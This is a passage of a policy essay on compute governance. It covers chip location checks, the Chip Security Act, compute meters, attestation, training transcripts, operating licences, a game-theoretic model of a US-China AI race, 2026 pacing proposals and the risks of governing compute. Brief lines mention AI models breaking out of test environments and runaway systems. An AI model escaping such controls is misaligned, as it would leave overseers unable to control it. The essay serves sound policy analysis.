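A chip's location also reveals little about who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore help against smuggling but not against the rentals that the United States restricted in November 2026.

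### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

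The act leaves open how strict the checks will be. It would accept facility inspections, company attestations or signal-delay checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation is only as reliable as the company making it, and CSET's researchers found that inventory software is not secure enough. If the Commerce Department accepts either as sufficient proof, the act will mainly catch careless exporters. Signal-delay checks would be more likely to catch deliberate smugglers.

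Chipmakers long disputed that such checks were possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said that Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions with him but never put anything in writing, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

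Nvidia's own software supports Foster's view. The company introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. Customers install it themselves, and it uses chips' operating data and network delays to estimate their location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) based outside the United States to use the software, which would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, at most about 1% of the world's stock by Epoch's estimate.

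Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to a large demonstration, but its users have been willing customers. Before the new requirement, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that fail to comply. Fleet Intelligence therefore shows that honest data centres can locate their chips, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could catch dishonest operators.

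The act also would not let officials switch off a smuggled chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

### How much a chip computes

Export officials mainly need to know where chips are, but applying a law with a training-compute threshold requires knowing how much computing the chips have done. Data centres already meter their electricity use, which gives a rough estimate of that computing. Training uses a lot of power at a steady rate. BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts.

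If inspectors know which chips a site has, they can also calculate the maximum amount of computation it could have done. In a day, 20,000 H100s can perform at most about 1.7 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers, so a run of 10^26 operations would take them at least 58 days. If the power meter shows that the site was nearly idle for most of a quarter, the site cannot have completed such a run in that quarter. This conclusion fails if the site has undeclared chips or a second power supply.

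High power use is much harder to interpret, since climate simulations also use a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as deployable for finding large sites but notes that no published study has measured how often it would misclassify other work as AI training.

Software can narrow this down by combining power data with signs such as network traffic and processor use. In cooperative conditions, classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were AI training and the classifier were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work.

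A meter on the chip would be more exact. The H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist cheating by the chip's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two more secure designs. One, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which counts down an allowance of computation. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The other, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.

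Both designs require R&D. One estimate is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. On that estimate, a programme that began in early 2027 would have enough chips in use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

A meter proves only how many operations one chip has performed. In a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations on 32,500 H100s, each chip would perform about 3 × 10^21. A chip used just as heavily to answer users' questions over the same period would have the same total. To apply a training threshold, the regulator would also have to know which chips had worked together and on what.

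### What a chip computes

Some chips can report which program they are running, a process called attestation. They do so from a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Nvidia, for example, builds a secret key into each H100. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, and it can then sign a report identifying the code it has loaded.

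A developer could use attestation to prove that it had run a particular safety test and obtained a particular result, or that it had kept a banned dataset out of training, without revealing the model's weights. These claims matter most for preventing accidents. The proof is reliable only if the manufacturer protected the keys, nobody has tampered with the chip, and the regulator has examined the program named in the attestation report. Even then, it does not show that the safety test was a good one.

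The larger practical problem is scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that attestation did not yet work across several AI chips at once, whereas frontier training uses thousands. It rated the method as requiring R&D, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation of its chips would support multi-chip attestation. Until then, attestation is better suited to checking a short test on one chip than a whole training run.

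In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training run itself. While a chip trains a model, its built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights and record a digital fingerprint of it. The developer would later give inspectors a training transcript, a record of the data, the settings and the sequence of snapshots. The inspectors would pick a segment, repeat the training from its first snapshot on the same data, and check whether they arrived at the next snapshot. The match need not be exact, because large clusters introduce small rounding differences.

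Inspectors could check a training run by repeating only a random sample of it. For a run of 10^26 operations, repeating 0.1% would take 10^23 operations, or about $390,000 of computing at the earlier rental price. A developer would not want to hand its weights to a rival's laboratory, so Shavit suggested using a neutral cluster that both sides trusted. Mathematical proofs that reveal only that a claim is true would make this cluster unnecessary, but he considered them too inefficient for training runs of this size.

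Transcripts show that a declared run happened as described. To find undeclared runs, inspectors would examine the logs of randomly chosen chips and ask the owner to account for each one. Suppose that a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 150 chips at random, the chance that at least one comes from the secret run is:

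1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

So a small team could monitor a very large stock of chips. The calculation assumes that every log is genuine and that the registry is complete. A country that has smuggled in or secretly made 20,000 chips could run them with no risk of being caught this way, because inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about.

Shavit acknowledged that secure and efficient protocols still needed research, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives his method the same "requires R&D" rating. Changes in how developers train models could make verification harder still. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are far from the frontier, but if the technique improves, inspectors will find it harder to identify all the chips used in a training run.

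Ball (2025) pointed out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update the weights of finished models almost weekly and may eventually let models learn continuously. A transcript of the original training would then describe a model no longer in use, so the developer would have to keep adding to the transcript.

### Whether a chip may run

Under the most forceful proposals, a chip would check for a signed, time-limited licence and slow down or stop when the licence expired. In a scheme described by RAND researchers, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance, so a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years. Intel already sells a product that unlocks features of its processors for a fee, which shows that companies can control a chip's functions after selling it. It is much harder to make a lock that can withstand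 a government with the chip in its own laboratory, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as requiring R&D.

A licence can enforce almost any rule, because the issuing authority decides what a chip's owner must do to get one, such as pass a location check or safety test, or pay a fine. For the same reason, a licence by itself provides no information about the chip. An authority that cannot verify where a chip is or what it computes can only renew every licence or withhold licences on suspicion.

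In an agreement between rivals, neither side would accept chip controls that only the other could unlock. Under multi-party approval, a large training run could start only after several governments had signed for it, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls few mechanisms speculative, but this is one of them, since no prototype exists.

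Some of the unsolved problems are political. If every government must sign, any one of them can halt the others' AI industries by not replying. If a majority is enough, two governments can combine against a third. The parties would also need to decide who holds the keys and what happens to a run when a signature is late.

### Which checks suit which risks

The readiness ratings in the table come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The uses in the last column are inferred from what each check can establish.

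| Check | What it can establish | What it assumes | Readiness | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who last declared owning a chip | Owners report every transfer | Near-term | Export enforcement, and a basis for the other checks |
| Signal delay | The chip was near a known server when it replied | The key is still in the chip and the server is honest | Near-term in software | Export enforcement |
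| Power monitoring | The most a site could have computed | No hidden chips or power supply | Deployable for rough detection | Finding large training sites |
| On-chip meter | How many operations a chip performed | The meter is intact and the regulator knows which chips worked together | Requires R&D | Training-compute thresholds |
| Attested hardware | A known program ran and gave a certain result | The maker is trustworthy and the chip intact | Requires R&D | Safety rules |
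| Training transcript | The declared data and computation produced the model | Genuine logs, a complete registry and a trusted place to repeat the training | Requires R&D | Agreements between rivals |
| Operating licence | An authority has permitted the chip to run | Nobody can break the lock | Requires R&D | Enforcing other rules |
| Multi-party approval | All the required parties consented to a run | The lock holds and the parties accept the voting rule | Speculative | Agreements between rivals |

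The best-developed checks help governments do what they already try to do, which is keep chips away from certain countries. These checks may reduce misuse by those states, but they would not stop an American company from training a dangerous model in a registered data centre. Safety rules require evidence about training and tests, and an agreement between rivals requires evidence that each side would accept even if it distrusted the other's companies and officials.

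None of the checks reveals a customer's purpose any better than a cloud provider's records do. Protection against malicious customers would still depend on verifying customers' identities and controlling access to the finished model.

The checks also have to withstand different kinds of opponents. A company trying to avoid paperwork would mostly attack software, and signed software already offers some protection. A government has the resources to open chips and study their circuits. This is slow, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it implausible that even a state could alter thousands of chips individually. The more serious danger is that a government interferes with a chip's design or manufacture, which would compromise every copy.

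No chip can be guaranteed secure against a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends aiming for chips that show when someone has tampered with them, the approach the International Atomic Energy Agency takes when it monitors nuclear material. Inspectors would open a sample of chips and compare them with the registry. Physical inspection needs no new technology. It takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous, though, so it seems likely to support the electronic checks for a long time.

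### The backdoor objection

Nvidia has argued that control mechanisms would make its chips less secure. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that building backdoors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers", according to a Semafor report reposted in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). If a government can disable a chip remotely, someone who steals the government's key can disable the same kind of chip in every hospital, bank or army that uses it.

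Foreign governments may also suspect a mechanism that does not exist. At the end of July 2025, shortly after the United States allowed sales of the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had one, and Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act. China had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, including its wish to promote Chinese chips, so the episode does not prove that the regulator feared a backdoor, but the calls for tracking gave it a plausible complaint.

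American enforcement has given buyers some grounds for suspicion. US authorities secretly put location trackers in chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Foreign buyers who have heard about the trackers may be slower to believe assurances that the chips themselves have no flaws, even though a tracker in a shipment is a separate matter.

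Dean Ball objected more broadly that nobody is likely to achieve absolute control over AI development, and that it may not be desirable for anyone to have it. He wanted governance to aim for "a modicum of order". On that view, a registry or a location check could be reasonable, but a universal lock on AI chips would go too far.

The first reply is that checking a chip does not require the power to disable it. A chip only has to sign a random number to answer a signal-delay check. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, quotes a clause saying that the act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that restricts where a chip works. This answers most of Nvidia's objection to location checks. Any added software can still have flaws, but the chip already contains the secure component that would sign the number.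 This argument does not defend operating licences, including those in Foster's planned bill, because a licence is useful only if someone can withhold it.

Advocates of licences and meters answer that the security parts of a chip could be open to inspection. The designers of FlexHEG recommend building the guarantee processor from open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that anyone can look for hidden functions. Its enclosure would erase the secret keys or permanently disable the chip if someone tried to break in. The designers are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early versions may have to be less secure. They also propose requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments for a chip's operating licence, so that no single country could use the lock against others.

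China's engineers can check an open design, but they would also need to know that the factory had followed it. The two sides could open random samples from each batch, or place their own inspectors in the factory while it made the security parts. Joint manufacture of this kind would address the backdoor objection better than publishing the design, but the United States would have to let a rival examine some of its most closely guarded technology.

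It would also have to happen before Huawei and SMIC become large producers, because their chips would contain the mechanism only if China agreed to include it.

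## Can compute limits slow a race that no developer can leave alone?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American AI leaders were coming to think progress might soon have to slow, but that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. A government can bind all of its own companies, but no authority can bind both the United States and China, so each has to guess what the other will do. A government that accepts meters or inspectors in its data centres gives up some secrecy, and it will do so only if it expects to be better off than if it raced.

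### The race as a game

Suppose each country can either pace its AI development or race. The payoffs below are invented. The American payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China paces, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pacing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. The United States does better by racing either way. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2, though both would prefer 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It fits the counterfactual test for structural risk, because a country persuaded to pace would lose a point while the other kept racing.

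An agreement can change the result if each side has a good enough chance of catching the other cheating. Suppose that a cheat who is caught gets 2, because both sides go back to racing, and one who escapes detection gets 4. If p is the chance of detection:

expected payoff from cheating = 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p

Pacing has a payoff of 3 as long as the other side also paces. It is therefore better than cheating only when detection is more than 50% likely, and at exactly 50% the two choices are equal. At 40%, cheating would have an expected payoff of 3.2, and the agreement would probably fail.

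People with different views of AI will assign different payoffs, and so will disagree about how reliable the checks must be. If a secret lead would be decisive and worth 12 instead of 4, cheating has to be 90% likely to be detected. If both governments think an open race would end in disaster and value it at 0, 25% is enough. A government that thought its own unchecked systems might escape its control could value racing alone at less than 3, and would then have no reason to cheat a partner that was pacing. Fear of accidents can make an agreement to reduce structural risk easier to keep.

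False alarms make the agreement harder to sustain. If the checks wrongly accuse an honest country one time in five, and each accusation ends the agreement, the value of pacing falls to 2.8 and the required chance of detection rises to 60%.

Repetition can help a great deal. Suppose that the countries play the game every year, and that a cheat keeps collecting 4 until the year after it is caught, when both start racing for good. If d is the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, pacing is the better choice when:

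d × (1 + p) ≥ 1

With d at 0.9, an 11% chance of detection each year is enough, but with d at 0.6, the chance has to be 67%. Governments that care mostly about the next election or summit have a low d, so they need much better checks. The calculation also assumes that the contest will continue next year. If a year's lead could settle it, the game is closer to the single round above.

### Why the proposals monitor chips

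*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. In the game, this means limiting something for which p is high. A UN (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI suggests compute because it is quantifiable and concentrated in few hands, two of the reasons Sastry and colleagues gave. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) finds that plans for a halt generally limit access to large quantities of chips or monitor their use.

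The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) that auditors need to monitor compute even to enforce rules that never mention it. Suppose that a company must wait three months before using a new model in its own research. An auditor would have to check that none of the company's internal jobs used the model and that the company had no other chips on which to run it. Similarly, a company could switch off a compulsory safety monitor on machines that the auditors did not know about.

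Lifland also warns against limiting only the largest training runs, because developers would keep improving their methods and build up what he calls a "software overhang". If efficiency triples each year, as discussed earlier, a developer could begin its next large run after a two-year ban with methods nine times as efficient. Capabilities could then jump suddenly, and a rival might steal the methods in the meantime. He would therefore prefer to cap all the compute a company uses for AI research and development, including small experiments. Such a cap would slow research that needs many chips but would hardly affect research that needs only a good idea. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* accepts that authorities may also have to restrict algorithmic research, which would be far harder to monitor.

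### What the 2026 proposals would limit

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. By one rough count of LinkedIn profiles, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

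Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Zvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and wise, since people could sign without agreeing on which dangers mattered or when to act. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "emerging risks" might mean either today's models breaking out of their test environments or machines replacing humanity. Micah Carroll, a signatory from OpenAI, mentioned both misuse and misalignment. The letter is good evidence that people inside the race feel its pressure, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on a limit, because they did not have to choose one.

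The Institute for Progress proposed an "if-then" rule for pacing automated AI research. Officials would identify the kinds of research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as running models for customers and developing new applications. The company could slow its research and still earn money from its chips, so pacing would cost it less than leaving them idle.

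Lifland proposes a smaller first step. Companies would regularly report how much compute they used for AI research and development, for safety research and for outside customers, and third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. A later rule could cap the share used for AI research and development. Under a 10% cap, a company with a million chips could use 100,000 for that purpose. The company might try to evade the cap by hiring an outside customer to do research and pass the results back, so auditors could not rely only on the company's own labels. Lifland would use the same records to enforce rules that depend on safeguards, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size until a company meets the required standard.

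A group that includes three Berkeley professors, one of economics and political science, one of statistics and one of philosophy, would go much further. In a commentary published by Mint, the three describe a "hardwired pause", in which the world would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips that only run approved models, including some with a model's design and weights built permanently into the circuits. As these chips replaced older ones, countries would lose the means to restart the race but could still use AI. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more.

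Inspectors would mainly watch the chip supply chain, which is easier than working out what millions of chips are computing. ASML's lithography machines, for instance, each fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Chips that already exist are harder to police. The professors say that training a model far beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to disguise. But they acknowledge that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 300,000 chips today would take about 1,200 after five years. A real pause should also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much. The professors also rely on the repeated game, and concede that policymakers may lack the patience it requires.

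In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chip controls are the most obvious way to throttle a rival's AI industry.

Researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere put more weight on cooperation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum, discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and how the two countries could develop checks that both trust. One such claim, from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is that a given group of chips is only running models, not training them. Shih and colleagues set no limit on AI development, and they stress that the available methods vary in maturity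 and need more research and testing.

The table compares the proposals. An asterisk marks an inference from the logic of the proposal.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Nobody yet; the letter calls for tools | Nothing |
| IFP | Automated AI research above a risk threshold | Countries would first have to prepare the checks | Incentives to move resources to other work |
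| Lifland | Nothing at first, then compute for AI research and development | Third-party auditors, ideally with government support | Depends on the later rule, for example a stop to large training runs |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Monitors at chip factories, after a census of existing chips | The agreement may collapse, and the cheat loses its future benefits |
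| Goldstein and Salib | The pace of AI development in both countries | Both governments or a joint body* | The United States resumes throttling* |
| Shih and colleagues | Nothing; the paper is about verification | Methods acceptable to both countries | Nothing |

A breach would automatically harm a country only if it ended an agreement between rivals. The American proposals rely on auditors and domestic law, which could bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not a Chinese developer. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, thought an agreement could start with just the United States and China.

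### If the United States slowed down alone

In December 2026, ChinaTalk questioned whether even the United States and China had to agree first. If Chinese developers depend on following American ones, they would slow down when the Americans did, rather than carry on at the same speed and overtake them, as many people assume. ChinaTalk estimated that China was six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States.

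The estimate starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, counted from public release. ChinaTalk thought the real gap was perhaps two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. It then used the Institute for Progress's estimate that the leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Past trends suggest that a gap of that size should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by distilling American models.

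ChinaTalk suspected that followers gain more than this, and called the whole advantage "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Followers can copy methods that others have already paid to test, buy training data for less months later, or steal secrets.

As a rough calculation, a sixteenfold advantage in compute is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. If American developers gave up half their compute, the lead from compute would fall from 13 months to a little under ten. If drafting still halved that, the actual lead would fall from six and a half months to just under five. Giving up three-quarters would leave about three months. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose a good part of its lead under a compute limit, but probably not all of it. However, if drafting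 instead always removes six and a half months, giving up three-quarters of the compute would erase the lead.

ChinaTalk also considered a rule requiring companies to delay the release of each new model for testing. If American developers released their models six months later, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap between them might hardly change. ChinaTalk did not count this as pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. The delay would give defenders more time to prepare for misuse but would do much less to prevent an accident with a model that a company was using internally.

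Recent reporting gives some support to the idea of Chinese dependence. According to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai's next flagship model was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Anonymous sources also said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and Z.ai says a new design lets one of its smaller models match much larger ones.

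The same events could also make China less dependent on foreign chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. In the short term, however, losing foreign chips would set China back severely. According to the Institute for Progress, cited in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both, the American advantage would grow from 16-fold to about 28-fold. On the rough scale above, that would add nearly three months to the lead from compute, almost as much as American developers would lose by giving up half of their own compute.

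If ChinaTalk is right, pacing while China races would be worth more to the United States than the 1 shown in the first table, because China would slow down as well. If it were worth more than 2, the United States would do better to pace even if China refused to. The US government would still have to bind all its companies, since none of them could rely on an American competitor slowing down.

But this could work only for a limited time. Once a follower catches up, it would keep advancing, though more slowly than before because it would have nobody left to follow. A lead of six or seven months might therefore allow the United States a modest slowdown without a treaty, but it could not support the decade-long pause that the Berkeley professors have in mind.

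### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

In September, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, during talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, President Trump and President Xi met at the White House. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American account also included a promise of a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the Chinese account, the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and AI must stay under human control.

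Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

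None of this limits AI development. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the September agreements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 helped them avoid miscalculation during later wars in the Middle East. But such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing military information under a European agreement.

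Sharing test methods could help prevent accidents, and an incident channel could stop a stolen model or a runaway system from causing a wider crisis. But neither changes what a country gains by racing or the chance that its rival will catch it. The dialogue might still help both countries prepare for a later agreement, and IFP recommends using it to develop joint guidelines and verification measures.

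### Leverage or trust

Proposals that need China's agreement conflict over how to get it. Goldstein and Salib would threaten to throttle compute, while Shih and colleagues want the United States and China to develop checks together. The UN brief on verification describes compute as contested because some countries already use it for export controls.

In the game, threatening to deny China chips can work. If denial would cut China's payoff from a continued race from 2 to 1, mutual pacing at 3 becomes much more attractive. But denial would also raise the United States' payoff from racing, and if that payoff rises above 3, the United States no longer wants the agreement the threat was meant to secure. The threat is therefore useful only if American leaders prefer a shared slowdown to a large lead and can convince China that they do. Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead would give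 China little reason to believe them.

China's government has also shown that it can tolerate being denied some chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because the country was building its own chips, although he thought it was many years behind. Chinese companies had asked for far more chips than their government would let in. The pressure therefore falls mainly on Moonshot, Tencent and other companies, while the government decides whether to accept a deal.

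Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the idea of a race oversimplifies what the two countries want. Private investment drives American AI, while state planning drives much of China's, and Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to seek a fully independent chip supply. If China cares more about independence and using AI in industry than about having the best model, it might accept a limit on frontier training fairly easily. It would be much less likely to accept foreign control over its chip factories, which the hardwired pause would require.

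The conflict is sharpest over counting chips. The hardwired pause and most other limits depend on a nearly complete count. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips in China were equivalent to about 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Declaring them would reveal them to the United States, which is trying to stop the smuggling, and could expose their suppliers. As long as the United States treats undeclared chips as evidence of a crime, China has good reason to keep them hidden, and every hidden chip lowers the chance of detecting a forbidden training run. An agreement would probably have to include an amnesty for chips already in the country.

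Leverage and trust can partly coexist, because a country can rely on a meter without trusting the other government. The United States could use export licences as a bargaining tool while engineers from both countries built the checks together. It would have to say clearly what China must do to have the restrictions lifted, and then lift them if China complied. Treasury Secretary Bessent currently leads on relations with China and helped create the AI dialogue, and his department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote access, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This overlap could make a bargain easier to coordinate, but it could also convince Chinese officials that any information they share will help to tighten the controls.

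The United States will soon have more to offer China, because some foreign data centres will need licences by 17 February 2027 to keep serving Chinese customers. Washington could grant these in return for verified limits on Chinese training, but China would presumably ask for the same limits on American developers. Trump said after Shenzhen that both he and Xi wanted regulations for AI, but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

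## What harm can compute governance itself do?

An authority that enforces limits on AI chips has to know who holds them and be able to cut off access. It could use the same powers to protect favoured companies, watch its critics or pressure weaker countries. Sastry and colleagues accepted that compute governance could "prop up the powerful" as well as promote safety.

### An advantage for those who already have chips

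The November 2026 export rule, which tightens the checks on front companies like those that allegedly obtained chips for Huawei, also shields established chip designers from some possible competitors. Chip factories and packaging companies anywhere need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the chips' designer is "approved" or "authorized". According to Holland & Knight, only designers headquartered in Taiwan or a group of favoured countries can qualify as authorised. Israeli designers are among those excluded and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

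The rule treats data-centre companies unequally too. According to Morrison Foerster, a Malaysian company now needs a licence to import H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, while an American competitor there is exempt as long as it meets reporting requirements. The exemption makes sense if the worry is smuggling, since US authorities can punish an American company more easily. But it also helps American cloud companies win customers in Malaysia.

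Security conditions can have the same effect even if no company is singled out. Suppose guards, staff vetting and paperwork cost $10 million a year regardless of the data centre's size. That is 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million.

Caps can favour large companies even more. Suppose a public reserve fills only half of each new chip order, as in the scheme Sastry and colleagues described. A company that owns a million chips and orders 200,000 more ends up with 1.1 million, about 8% fewer than it wanted. A newcomer that orders its first 20,000 ends up with 10,000, half of what it wanted.

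A measure against misuse can increase structural risk. Companies that benefit from it have reason to lobby for more rules of the same kind, and the government comes to depend on a few of them for information and compliance. Replacing one greedy executive would change little, because the next would face the same incentives.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues expected oversight of compute providers to have only a limited effect on competition. Their scheme would cover only providers that can support large-scale AI and customers whose computing jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining the industry, so compute governance did not create the industry's concentration.

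This is a good defence of reporting duties, which cost little compared with a training run of that size. It is a weaker defence of denials and caps, because they would cover companies trying to become frontier developers. The exemption for everyone else may also shrink. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged the worry that, as companies use more compute, a threshold that seems high today will cover a sizable part of the industry.

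Supporters of a shared slowdown may welcome having few developers, because it makes agreement easier. Someone who fears concentrated power would see the same arrangement as a government-backed cartel.

### What customer records can reveal

Records of computing can expose private activity, because people now use computers for everything from medical care to politics. They can also expose trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues noted that a company that learned how much compute a competitor's model took would know how much it had to invest to match it.

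The November rule gives private companies some of this information, because it requires server makers to keep records of a data centre's customer checks. If a data centre in Japan supplies detailed records, an American server maker could learn which companies rent there and who is behind them, and it might also sell to their competitors. The data centre can hardly refuse, because refusing can block its purchase of the servers.

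The rule is too new for anyone to know how officials will use such customer records. A government that collected them to find military customers could later search them for foreign companies building rival products, or for a large customer that had annoyed it. A central store of customer data could also attract thieves. Sastry and colleagues warned that leaks could undermine trust between competitors and make a race worse, so a careless reporting scheme might increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

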